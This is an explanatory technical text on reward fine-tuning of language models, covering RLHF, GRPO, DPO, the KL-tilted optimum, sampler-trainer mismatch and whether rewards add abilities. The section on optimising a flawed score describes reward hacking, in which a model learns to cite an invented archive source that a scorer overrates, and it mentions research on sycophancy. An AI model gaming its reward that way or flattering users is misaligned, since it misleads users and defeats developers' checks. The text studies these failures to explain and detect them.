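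In the last stage, the model generated responses to 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them without human involvement. The contractors preferred the responses of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the score is only an estimate of what these contractors liked. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time. If most contractors believed that the bridge opened in 1931, the reward model would probably favour "In 1931".

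Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the outcome. The program always gives the same response the same score, but it works only for tasks with a checkable result, and it measures only what its developers thought to test. For example, a checker that searched each response for "1932" would also give a point to "In 1931, 1932 or 1933", which doesn't commit to one year.

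### Comparing responses within a group

InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a further network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant that needs less memory because it has no critic. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ responses with scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

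$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $s$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

If only one response in a group of five is right ("In 1932"), the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The right response gets an advantage of +2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If only one response in a group of 16 is right, its advantage is +3.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes and to rare failures on easy questions. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a trade-off and notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods.

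When every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, so the comparison provides no signal. On the bridge question, a group of five contains no right answer 33% of the time, and a group of 16 about 3% of the time. Larger groups take more computation but leave fewer questions without a signal.

PPO and GRPO both reuse a batch of samples for several updates, so they limit how far one batch can move a token's probability. With the common limit of 20%, a successful sample stops raising the probability of "1932" after "In" once it has risen from 0.333 to 0.40. This limit is measured against the model that generated the batch, whereas the KL penalty compares the current model with the reference model from the start of training. GRPO originally included both, but some later setups, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the KL penalty.

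### Deriving the optimum

With a KL penalty, we can work out exactly which distribution the training aims for. Let $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model and $q$ the model in training. The objective for one prompt is the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward each nat of divergence costs. Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

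$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y\mid x)\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad J(q)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum. Statisticians call $q^*$ an exponential tilt of the reference distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

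On the bridge question with $\beta=0.5$, the reward of 1 multiplies the weight of "In 1932" by $e^2$, or 7.39, raising it from 0.20 to 1.478. The other three responses keep their total weight of 0.80, so $Z$ is 2.278. The probability of "In 1932" rises to 1.478/2.278 = 0.649, and that of "Unknown" falls to 0.400/2.278 = 0.176.

| $\beta$ | "Unknown" | "In 1931" | "In 1932" (true) | "In 1933" | KL divergence from the reference, in nats |
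|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.221 | 0.292 | 0.133 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.186 | 0.405 | 0.112 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.649 | 0.066 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.932 | 0.013 | 1.27 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

A model trained on a perfect checker stops at 65% because going further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. At $\beta=0.5$, always answering "In 1932" earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.805, for a score of 0.195. That is slightly worse than not training at all, which scores 0.20. The tilted distribution scores 0.41.

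Without the penalty, the objective is highest when all the probability is on the highest-scoring response, or is split in any proportion among responses that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. It does no harm on the bridge question, but it is a problem when a user asks for ten stories and wants them to be different.

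The tilt multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so it preserves their ratio. "Unknown" is 1.6 times as likely as "In 1931" in nearly every row of the table because both have a reward of 0. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that the same holds for correct responses. This optimum therefore does not explain why fine-tuned models often settle on one of several correct answers. The tilt also depends on the probabilities that the reference model already assigns. At $\beta=0.5$, a correct response with a probability of one in a billion rises to only about seven in a billion, which is why some researchers doubt that rewards add abilities.

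Real training may not reach this optimum. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, call the tilt a simplifying assumption. Nicolicioiu and colleagues consider it a reasonable model of runs without an explicit penalty, because these start from the reference model and rarely continue to convergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. The KL divergence at the end of training is therefore more informative about how far a model has moved than the value of $\beta$ in a technical report, which isn't enough on its own.

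### Why a response must appear before a reward can help

Supervised fine-tuning and reward fine-tuning can both make "In 1932" more likely, but the sizes of their updates differ. We can compare them by treating the four responses as a single choice, where softmax turns one score per response into probabilities. Supervised training on "In 1932" follows the gradient of $\log q(\text{In 1932})$ with respect to these scores, which is $1-q(\text{In 1932})$ for the target's score and $-q(y)$ for the score of each other response $y$. The expected reward is $q(\text{In 1932})$. Since the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the reward gradient is the supervised gradient multiplied by $q(\text{In 1932})$.

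| Push on the internal score of | "Unknown" | "In 1931" | "In 1932" (true) | "In 1933" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on "In 1932" | −0.40 | −0.25 | +0.80 | −0.15 |
| Expected reward | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.16 | −0.03 |

The reward update points in the same direction as the supervised update but is only 0.20 times its size, because the model samples "In 1932" 20% of the time. If the model produced the right answer once in 10,000 tries, the factor would be 0.0001, while the supervised update would be close to its maximum size. With 16 samples per question, about one group in 625 would contain a right answer, and every response in the other groups would score zero. The model can't learn from a correct response it never samples, however high the reward, so developers often use supervised examples to make such responses common enough to sample.

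GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In large groups, this would raise the factor from 0.20 to 0.5 on the ordinary bridge question and from 0.0001 to 0.01 on the hard version.

Supervised training on this one example continues until "In 1932" has all the probability, while training on the penalised reward stops at 0.649. Supervised training minimises the KL divergence from the examples to the model, and reward training minimises it from the model to the tilted target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study the consequences in a simplified setting where the old and new behaviours are each represented by a bell curve. In this setting, supervised training on new examples alone drives the share of the old behaviour to zero, while reward training towards a target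 that includes the old behaviour preserves it. Much of that contrast comes from what each target contains, because mixing old examples into the supervised data also preserves the old behaviour.

### Training on preferences without sampling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the tilt formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{q^*(y\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

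$Z$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{q(y_w\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{q(y_l\mid x)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor freshly generated responses. Suppose people prefer "In 1932" to "Unknown" in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the loss is lowest when the odds of "In 1932" against "Unknown" are 7.4 times their value before fine-tuning, the same as in the tilted distribution. Dandapanthula and colleagues confirm that PPO-based RLHF and DPO share this optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the formula used to train the reward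 model.

DPO and RLHF can behave differently in practice. If every comparison in the data favours "In 1932", the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so $\beta$ doesn't limit the gap and the developers have to stop the training. The loss also depends only on that gap, so it can fall while both responses become less likely and some third response becomes more likely. RLHF would sample the third response and score it, whereas DPO has no information about responses outside its pairs.

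### Getting the same effect from decoding

A scorer can improve a model's output without any training. In best-of-n selection, the model generates $n$ responses and the software returns the one with the highest score. With four samples and a checker, the chance that at least one response to the bridge question is "In 1932" is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. With 16 samples, it is 97%. Without the checker, the model would still be right only 20% of the time.

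Best-of-n does not generally reproduce the tilted distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a softer version that gets closer by picking response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_i/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and four samples, it returns "In 1932" 45% of the time. As the number of samples grows, this share approaches the 65% that reward fine-tuning aims for. Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and such decoding methods as two ways of approximating the same target. Training takes a lot of computation once, whereas selection requires generating $n$ responses to every question. Selection also needs a scorer that works on users' questions as they arrive, and developers usually have an answer key only for training problems.

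The connection also extends to the power distribution, which raises each response's probability to a power and renormalises once. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, take the reference model's own log-probability as the reward. The tilt then multiplies $q_{\text{ref}}$ by $q_{\text{ref}}^{1/\beta}$, which gives

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

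At $\beta=1$ the exponent is 2, which makes the true answer to the bridge question less likely. Such a reward contains no information about the world, so, like power sampling, it can raise accuracy only where likely responses tend to be correct. Tomihari and Sato find that the gains on reasoning tasks depend on this tendency. They also train a model on samples from its own power distribution, and the trained model matches or exceeds power sampling with much less computation per answer. An improvement after training with a reward is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model learned any facts from the reward.

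### Sampling settings during training

During reward fine-tuning, the decoding procedure determines which responses get a score. Greedy decoding on the bridge question would generate "In 1931" every time, so every score would be 0 and training would not change the model.

Truncation has a subtler effect. With top-p at 0.5, the model samples only "In 1931" (56%) and "In 1932" (44%). If the trainer ignores the truncation, the average pushes on the four internal scores are 0, −0.25, +0.25 and 0, instead of −0.08, −0.05, +0.16 and −0.03. Training separates the two sampled years quickly but does not directly push on "Unknown", the most likely response. If users later run the model without truncation, they will see "Unknown" more often than they would expect from the training scores.

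Lowering the temperature makes the responses in a group more alike, so more groups have identical scores and contribute nothing. Raising it produces rarer responses, but more of them are incoherent. A suitable temperature produces both successes and failures on most questions, and usually has to change as the model improves. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make this sampling more efficient, concludes that doing so changes either the distribution of the training data or the information available to the update.

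A trainer that has the sampler's probabilities can correct for some of these differences with importance weights. It multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. A token that the sampler draws too often then counts for less, but no weight can correct for a response that the sampler never produces.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

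Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with the same weights and settings, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities because of rounding differences like those that make greedy decoding unrepeatable. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny difference can change which sub-networks the model uses, and the effect then spreads through the later layers.

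The sampler and the trainer give most tokens nearly the same probability. But *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that severe disagreement on a few tokens, or even one, often triggered a collapse in training. The sampler might give such a token a probability above 0.4 while the trainer gives it about 0.01. The average difference for the other tokens in the same text was around 0.001.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. It compares a standard sampler with a new one, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. Otherwise identical REINFORCE runs trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems. With the standard sampler, the average training reward reached 0.574, began to fall after step 280 and dropped to 0.255. The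 score on a set of competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score 0.534.

A smaller Qwen3 model trained with GRPO showed the same contrast. Its training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact but collapsed to almost zero in one common setup with the standard sampler. In a separate check on the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantages, while none did with VeXact. The experiments cover only a few models and tasks, but the sampler was the only difference between the runs, so they are strong evidence that rounding can ruin a run even when the reward is good.

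Exact matching slows down sampling, so most developers use importance weights instead. These are correct on average but can be very noisy. A token with probability 0.4 under the trainer and 0.01 under the sampler would get a weight of 40. Developers usually cap the weight, which makes training more stable but introduces some error.

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed cap falls on the wrong tokens. If $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the weight is

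$$p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the odds differ by a factor of 2, the weight is 1.5 for a token with $p=0.5$ but only 1.01 for one with $p=0.99$. A fixed cap on the weight therefore acts mostly on tokens about which the model is uncertain, even when the disagreement is no larger there. One proposed method caps the disagreement itself. In its developers' tests, it had the best average among the corrections compared, across three mixture-of-experts models and five mathematics benchmarks. Nobody else appears to have tested it yet.

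### Optimising a flawed score

Everything so far has assumed that the score is right. Suppose instead that the scorer for the bridge question is a reward model that likes answers with sources. It gives 1 to "In 1932" and 0 to the other usual responses, but 2 to "In 1933, according to the city archive", which invents its source. The reference model writes this once in 1,000 tries, and its other responses are as before. The tilt formula gives the result of optimising this score harder and harder:

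| $\beta$ | Average score | Share of "In 1932" (true) | Share with the invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 63% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 74% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 57% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1% | 99% |

At first the flawed score is useful, and accuracy rises from 20% to 74%. Then the invented source displaces the true answer, because the tilt multiplies its probability by $e^{2/\beta}$ and that of the true answer by only $e^{1/\beta}$. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. The score improves throughout, so the training curve doesn't show the problem.

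The same thing happens with real models. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues, who measured how the true reward deteriorates as a model optimises a learned substitute harder. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that the penalty let models earn more of the substitute reward at the same KL divergence, but no more of the true reward. Ouyang and colleagues, who added a KL penalty to InstructGPT to limit this over-optimisation, also saw scores fall on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation while the contractors' ratings rose. They greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reward training. The tests measured abilities that the reward didn't cover, so the losses are a related problem rather than a clear case of a model exploiting a mistaken score.

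The invented example shows which signs to look for. Between $\beta=0.25$ and $\beta=0.2$, the average score rises from 1.15 to 1.40 while accuracy falls from 74% to 57%, so a measure not used in training would reveal the problem. One feature, here the mention of an archive, also becomes hundreds of times more common than in the reference model. The scorer judges 99.9% of the reference model's responses correctly, but only 58% of the responses at $\beta=0.2$. Developers who validate a scorer on ordinary outputs before training can easily miss its errors, because a sample of 100 responses from the reference model has less than a 10% chance of containing one that the scorer gets wrong.

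Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore propose drawing the outputs for expert review from the responses the model would favour if it optimised the current scorer, or a slightly different one. In their mathematical model, the scorer overrates some rare bad outputs, and each expert label corrects its score for only one output. If there are 100 such outputs, together making up 1% of the reference model's text, their theorems imply that even 7,000 labels on ordinary samples would very probably not fix the problem. About 1,500 labels on samples chosen by their method would fix it with 95% probability.

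They also tested the idea on two practical tasks, clinical note writing and a controlled test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected an AI judge with expert labels on the original model's outputs, but decreased when they used labels on the shifted samples. The usual alternative is to collect human comparisons on the current model's outputs and retrain the reward model between rounds. This can also cover the responses that matter, but each round needs new annotations and another training run.

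## Does reward fine-tuning add abilities or make existing ones likelier?

A reward can only reinforce responses that the model already samples, so reward fine-tuning might only raise the probability of good responses the model could already give. Researchers call this sharpening. The alternative is expansion, in which the model learns to solve problems it previously had almost no chance of solving. People who say that reinforcement learning taught a model to reason usually assume expansion. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

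### Giving a model many attempts

The usual test gives each model many attempts at every problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem has probability $p$ of being correct, then pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. On the bridge question $p$ is 0.2, so pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 67%.

In practice nobody knows $p$, so testers draw $n$ responses and count the number $c$ that are right. Putting $c/n$ into the formula gives values that are too low on average. With ten samples on the bridge question, this shortcut averages 59% for pass@5 instead of 67%. Most papers use an estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021:

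$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no right response. Each group is a fair trial of $k$ attempts, so the estimate is correct on average, provided $n$ is at least $k$. If two of ten samples are right, 56 of the 252 groups of five contain no right response, and the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 78%.

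Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises. Suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001:

| Attempts | Mean pass@k before training | Mean pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 16 | 81% | 51% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 53% |

The trained model is ahead for up to six attempts and falls behind at the seventh. It still solves the second problem once in 1,000 tries, so it would catch up if it had many thousands of attempts. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so under plain sampling any model would eventually produce any solution. Pass@k therefore measures what a model can solve within $k$ attempts, and it also depends on the decoding procedure. Top-p sampling, for example, gives some responses zero probability, however large $k$ is.

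With a perfect checker, the tilted distribution that reward fine-tuning aims for makes a right answer more likely on every prompt, which raises pass@k at every $k$. The training objective therefore doesn't explain a fall in pass@k. Training may have stopped far from the optimum, or updates on some problems may have changed the model's responses to others.

### Evidence that rewards only sharpen

The best-known case for sharpening is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025). According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026), RLVR often raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large $k$ no higher than in the base model, and sometimes lower. Yue et al. concluded that current RLVR mainly helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently.

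Cai and colleagues got a similar average when they ran ordinary RLVR on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Across three sets of mathematics problems, pass@256 fell by an average of 0.5 points. But that average combines large changes in both directions. For a Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, pass@1 rose from 9.2% to 12.4% while pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. For a Qwen3 model on a harder contest, pass@256 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%. Each of the contest's 30 problems counts for 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer is unlikely to explain the gain.

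Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, improved mathematical accuracy with rewards that were only weakly, or even negatively, related to correctness, as Talwar, Nemeth and Moss report in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026). On the bridge question, a checker that rewarded only wrong answers would make "In 1932" rarer. If such a reward makes a model better at mathematics, the improvement can't come from information about which answers are right. It must bring out something the model already had, such as a more careful way of setting out its work.

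Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards. A coin-toss reward raises each response's probability as often as it lowers it, so the average REINFORCE update is zero. Any consistent effect has to come from another part of the training, perhaps the limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. These results are a good reason to compare any RLVR gain with the gain from a run on meaningless rewards. Accurate rewards might still improve the same model further, or on different problems.

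Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the change inside a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They trained a single sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses internal states as a set of features, on states from the original model and all its later versions. This gave each feature the same meaning at every stage of training, so they could measure its growth. GRPO mainly strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. About 86% of the strengthening came in the first 50 training steps.

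Much of the measured gain came from better formatting. Du and colleagues scored each response both strictly, requiring the right answer inside the expected markers, and leniently, ignoring the markers. Training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed lenient accuracy much less. When they added the features that training had strengthened to the original model's internal states, without reward training, strict accuracy reached 19.2%. The original model could already produce many of these answers, but not in the format that strict scoring required.

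They also studied a mathematical version of the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. After reward training, its greedy responses were right on 29 problems where the base model's had been wrong. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each of the 29:

| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

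The base model could therefore already produce every "new" solution. However, this is a weak test of whether reward fine-tuning adds abilities, because the problems are easy and a single sample from the base model was right almost a quarter of the time. Greedy decoding did not show this, just as it does not show the year 1932 on the bridge question.

### Evidence that rewards extend a model's reach

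The same experiments suggest that longer training can also improve reasoning. When Du and colleagues resumed training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting can't explain this increase, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They also cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model is able to solve.

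Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, asked whether sharpening depends on a model's training before reward fine-tuning. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applied GRPO to copies saved during pretraining. For a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially.

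The result was different when supervised fine-tuning came first. In the example Bansal and colleagues give, pass@32 rose during that stage and then fell slightly during reward training, while pass@1 kept rising. They suggest that the supervised stage had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reward training could only refine them. On this view, sharpening results partly from the usual order of training rather than from the reward objective itself.

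Reward training could raise both pass@1 and pass@32 in these experiments, but the gains depended heavily on pretraining. Some runs on copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens didn't improve at all, depending on the random seed, and the headline figures come from the runs that did. Direct reward training was less effective on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gains there much more than making the model four times larger. A base model's pass@k was also a good predictor of its score after reward training.

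Formatting may account for part of this gain too. The early copies couldn't reliably follow instructions, and the reward included points for format. Bansal and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the base models eight worked examples in the prompt, but unlike Du and colleagues, they didn't report a separate score that ignores format.

Cai and colleagues deliberately tried to expand the range of problems a model can solve. In ordinary RLVR, the model learns nothing from a problem if every sample fails, and these problems matter most for such expansion. Their method samples each training problem up to 256 times and sorts the problems by how many attempts the model needs to solve them once. It then selects ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve within 256. A teacher writes solutions to these 20, and the model gets a little supervised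 fine-tuning on them, followed by GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average over the original models. Counting each model separately, the original models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. After training, 350 problems were unsolved, which implies that the models also lost 38 they had solved before. This is the clearest evidence that a training recipe containing rewards can extend the range of problems a model can solve. But the recipe also includes solutions from an outside teacher, and Cai and colleagues compared it only with the original models and with ordinary RLVR, so we can't tell how much of the gain the teacher's solutions would have produced without the rewards.

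### Can a decoding procedure do the same?

If reward fine-tuning only sharpens a model, sharpening the base model's distribution during decoding should have the same effect. Karan and Du tested this with power sampling, which favours whole responses that the base model already considers likely. They compared it with GRPO training on MATH problems. The table shows accuracy at the first attempt on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks:

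| Model and test | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Karan and Du conclude that power sampling nearly matches GRPO on mathematics and can beat it elsewhere. But lowering the temperature alone produces much of the gain over plain sampling. On MATH500, power sampling's improvement over low-temperature sampling was 61% of GRPO's for the first Qwen model and 70% for the second. The Phi results are better evidence of a poor training run than of the limits of rewards, because GRPO barely improved that model on MATH500 and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to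 13.4%.

Power sampling also did better than GRPO when the models had several attempts, and it matched the base model when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. Karan and Du measured the likelihood that the base model assigned to each method's responses. GRPO's responses clustered near the highest values, while power sampling's were more spread out, so GRPO had sharpened the distribution more than power sampling, which was meant to imitate GRPO.

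Talwar and colleagues question whether these samplers draw from the power distribution at all. One of them, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. In their test it started with 64 partial responses, but within 64 tokens the weight was concentrated on so few that they were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted responses. By the end, all the responses descended from six different beginnings. At high powers, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler that Karan and Du used accepted almost no changes except those that made the text more probable, so it got stuck near one response.

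Much simpler selection methods produced most of the gain from sequential Monte Carlo. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1% and sequential Monte Carlo scored 70.6%. Generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%, while selecting the likeliest partial responses every 64 tokens scored 70.0%. But selecting partial responses did worse than low-temperature sampling on a set of graduate-level science questions, so choosing likely text isn't a dependable way to improve reasoning.

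To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it. The base model's responses became uselessly short, for the same reason that exact search in translation returns empty sentences. The samplers had avoided this problem because they did not sample accurately from the power distribution. An instruction-tuned Qwen model did improve, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 compared with 75.4% from low-temperature sampling, but a Phi model gained less than it had from sequential Monte Carlo.

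They also found that mild sharpening of the Qwen model, with a power of 1.5, raised its pass@k at large $k$. Bansal and colleagues define expansion as a rise in pass@k at large $k$, so this training would count as expansion even though it used no outside information about right answers. A higher pass@k shows that a model reaches more solutions within the budget, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the solutions are new.

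The decoding experiments also don't separate two meanings of sharpening. A power distribution favours likely responses, whereas a correct reward favours right ones, and on the bridge question these have opposite effects. Reward fine-tuning could therefore do something that power sampling can't, even if it only produces responses the base model could already have given.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

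Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several explanations on one pair of models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, without supervised fine-tuning, and tested the base and trained models on 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school contest. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. Each model had 16 attempts per problem, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Pass@1 was 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the RL model.

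Power sampling recovered little of that difference. On the 2024 problems, power sampling scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and greedy decoding 16.7%. On the 2025 problems, the scores were 13.8%, 9.6% and 13.3%, respectively. Power sampling helped more on MATH500, but achieved only 18% of the gain from reward training. On AIME, 22.4% of its responses contained no final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling, and more ended in repetition. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and this output limit. Their baseline also used a fairly low temperature, so it already included some of the benefit that Karan and Du had measured from plain sampling.

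Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid of the two models. At each position, the software compares the two models' most likely next tokens. It uses the RL model's token where they differ and samples from the base model everywhere else. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions, so the base model generated the other 96% of the text. The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reward training (95% interval, 77% to 109%).

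All of the hybrid's responses began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, so Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with that word and then continue on its own. They also tried rules that inserted "Wait", which the RL model wrote about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

| Condition on 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
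| Base model, first word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same first word, base model's own likeliest token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Hybrid with the RL model's tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

So a single word recovered 35% of the gain. The word contains no mathematics, so it must have steered the base model towards a kind of text in which it reasons better. The 35% figure is somewhat uncertain, because the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs, and forcing the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

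The later tokens contributed more, adding another 5.2 points to pass@1 with the same first word. In the third row of the table, the base model's own most likely tokens gave less than a third of the benefit, so the gain didn't come mainly from committing to one token instead of drawing at random. The rules for "Wait" made the model worse, apparently because they interrupted reasoning that was going well. The RL model's "Wait" was useful because of where it came. In one successful response, the hybrid had added 404 and 405 to get 809 when the RL model supplied "Wait", and the hybrid then checked for double counting.

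Zhang and colleagues examined the hybrid's successes on 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text made ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re".

Four percent of an average hybrid response is about 250 tokens, which is more than the few decisions mentioned in the paper's subtitle. The base model continues from each of these tokens, so they affect much more of the response than their number suggests. Hybrid responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's and almost as long as the RL model's. The RL model also had to process all the text so far at every step to supply the right token. The experiment shows that most of the improvement comes from a small share of the token choices and that the base model can make the rest, but it doesn't show that those few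 choices are simple.

With many more samples, the hybrid moved ahead of both models:

| Attempts | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
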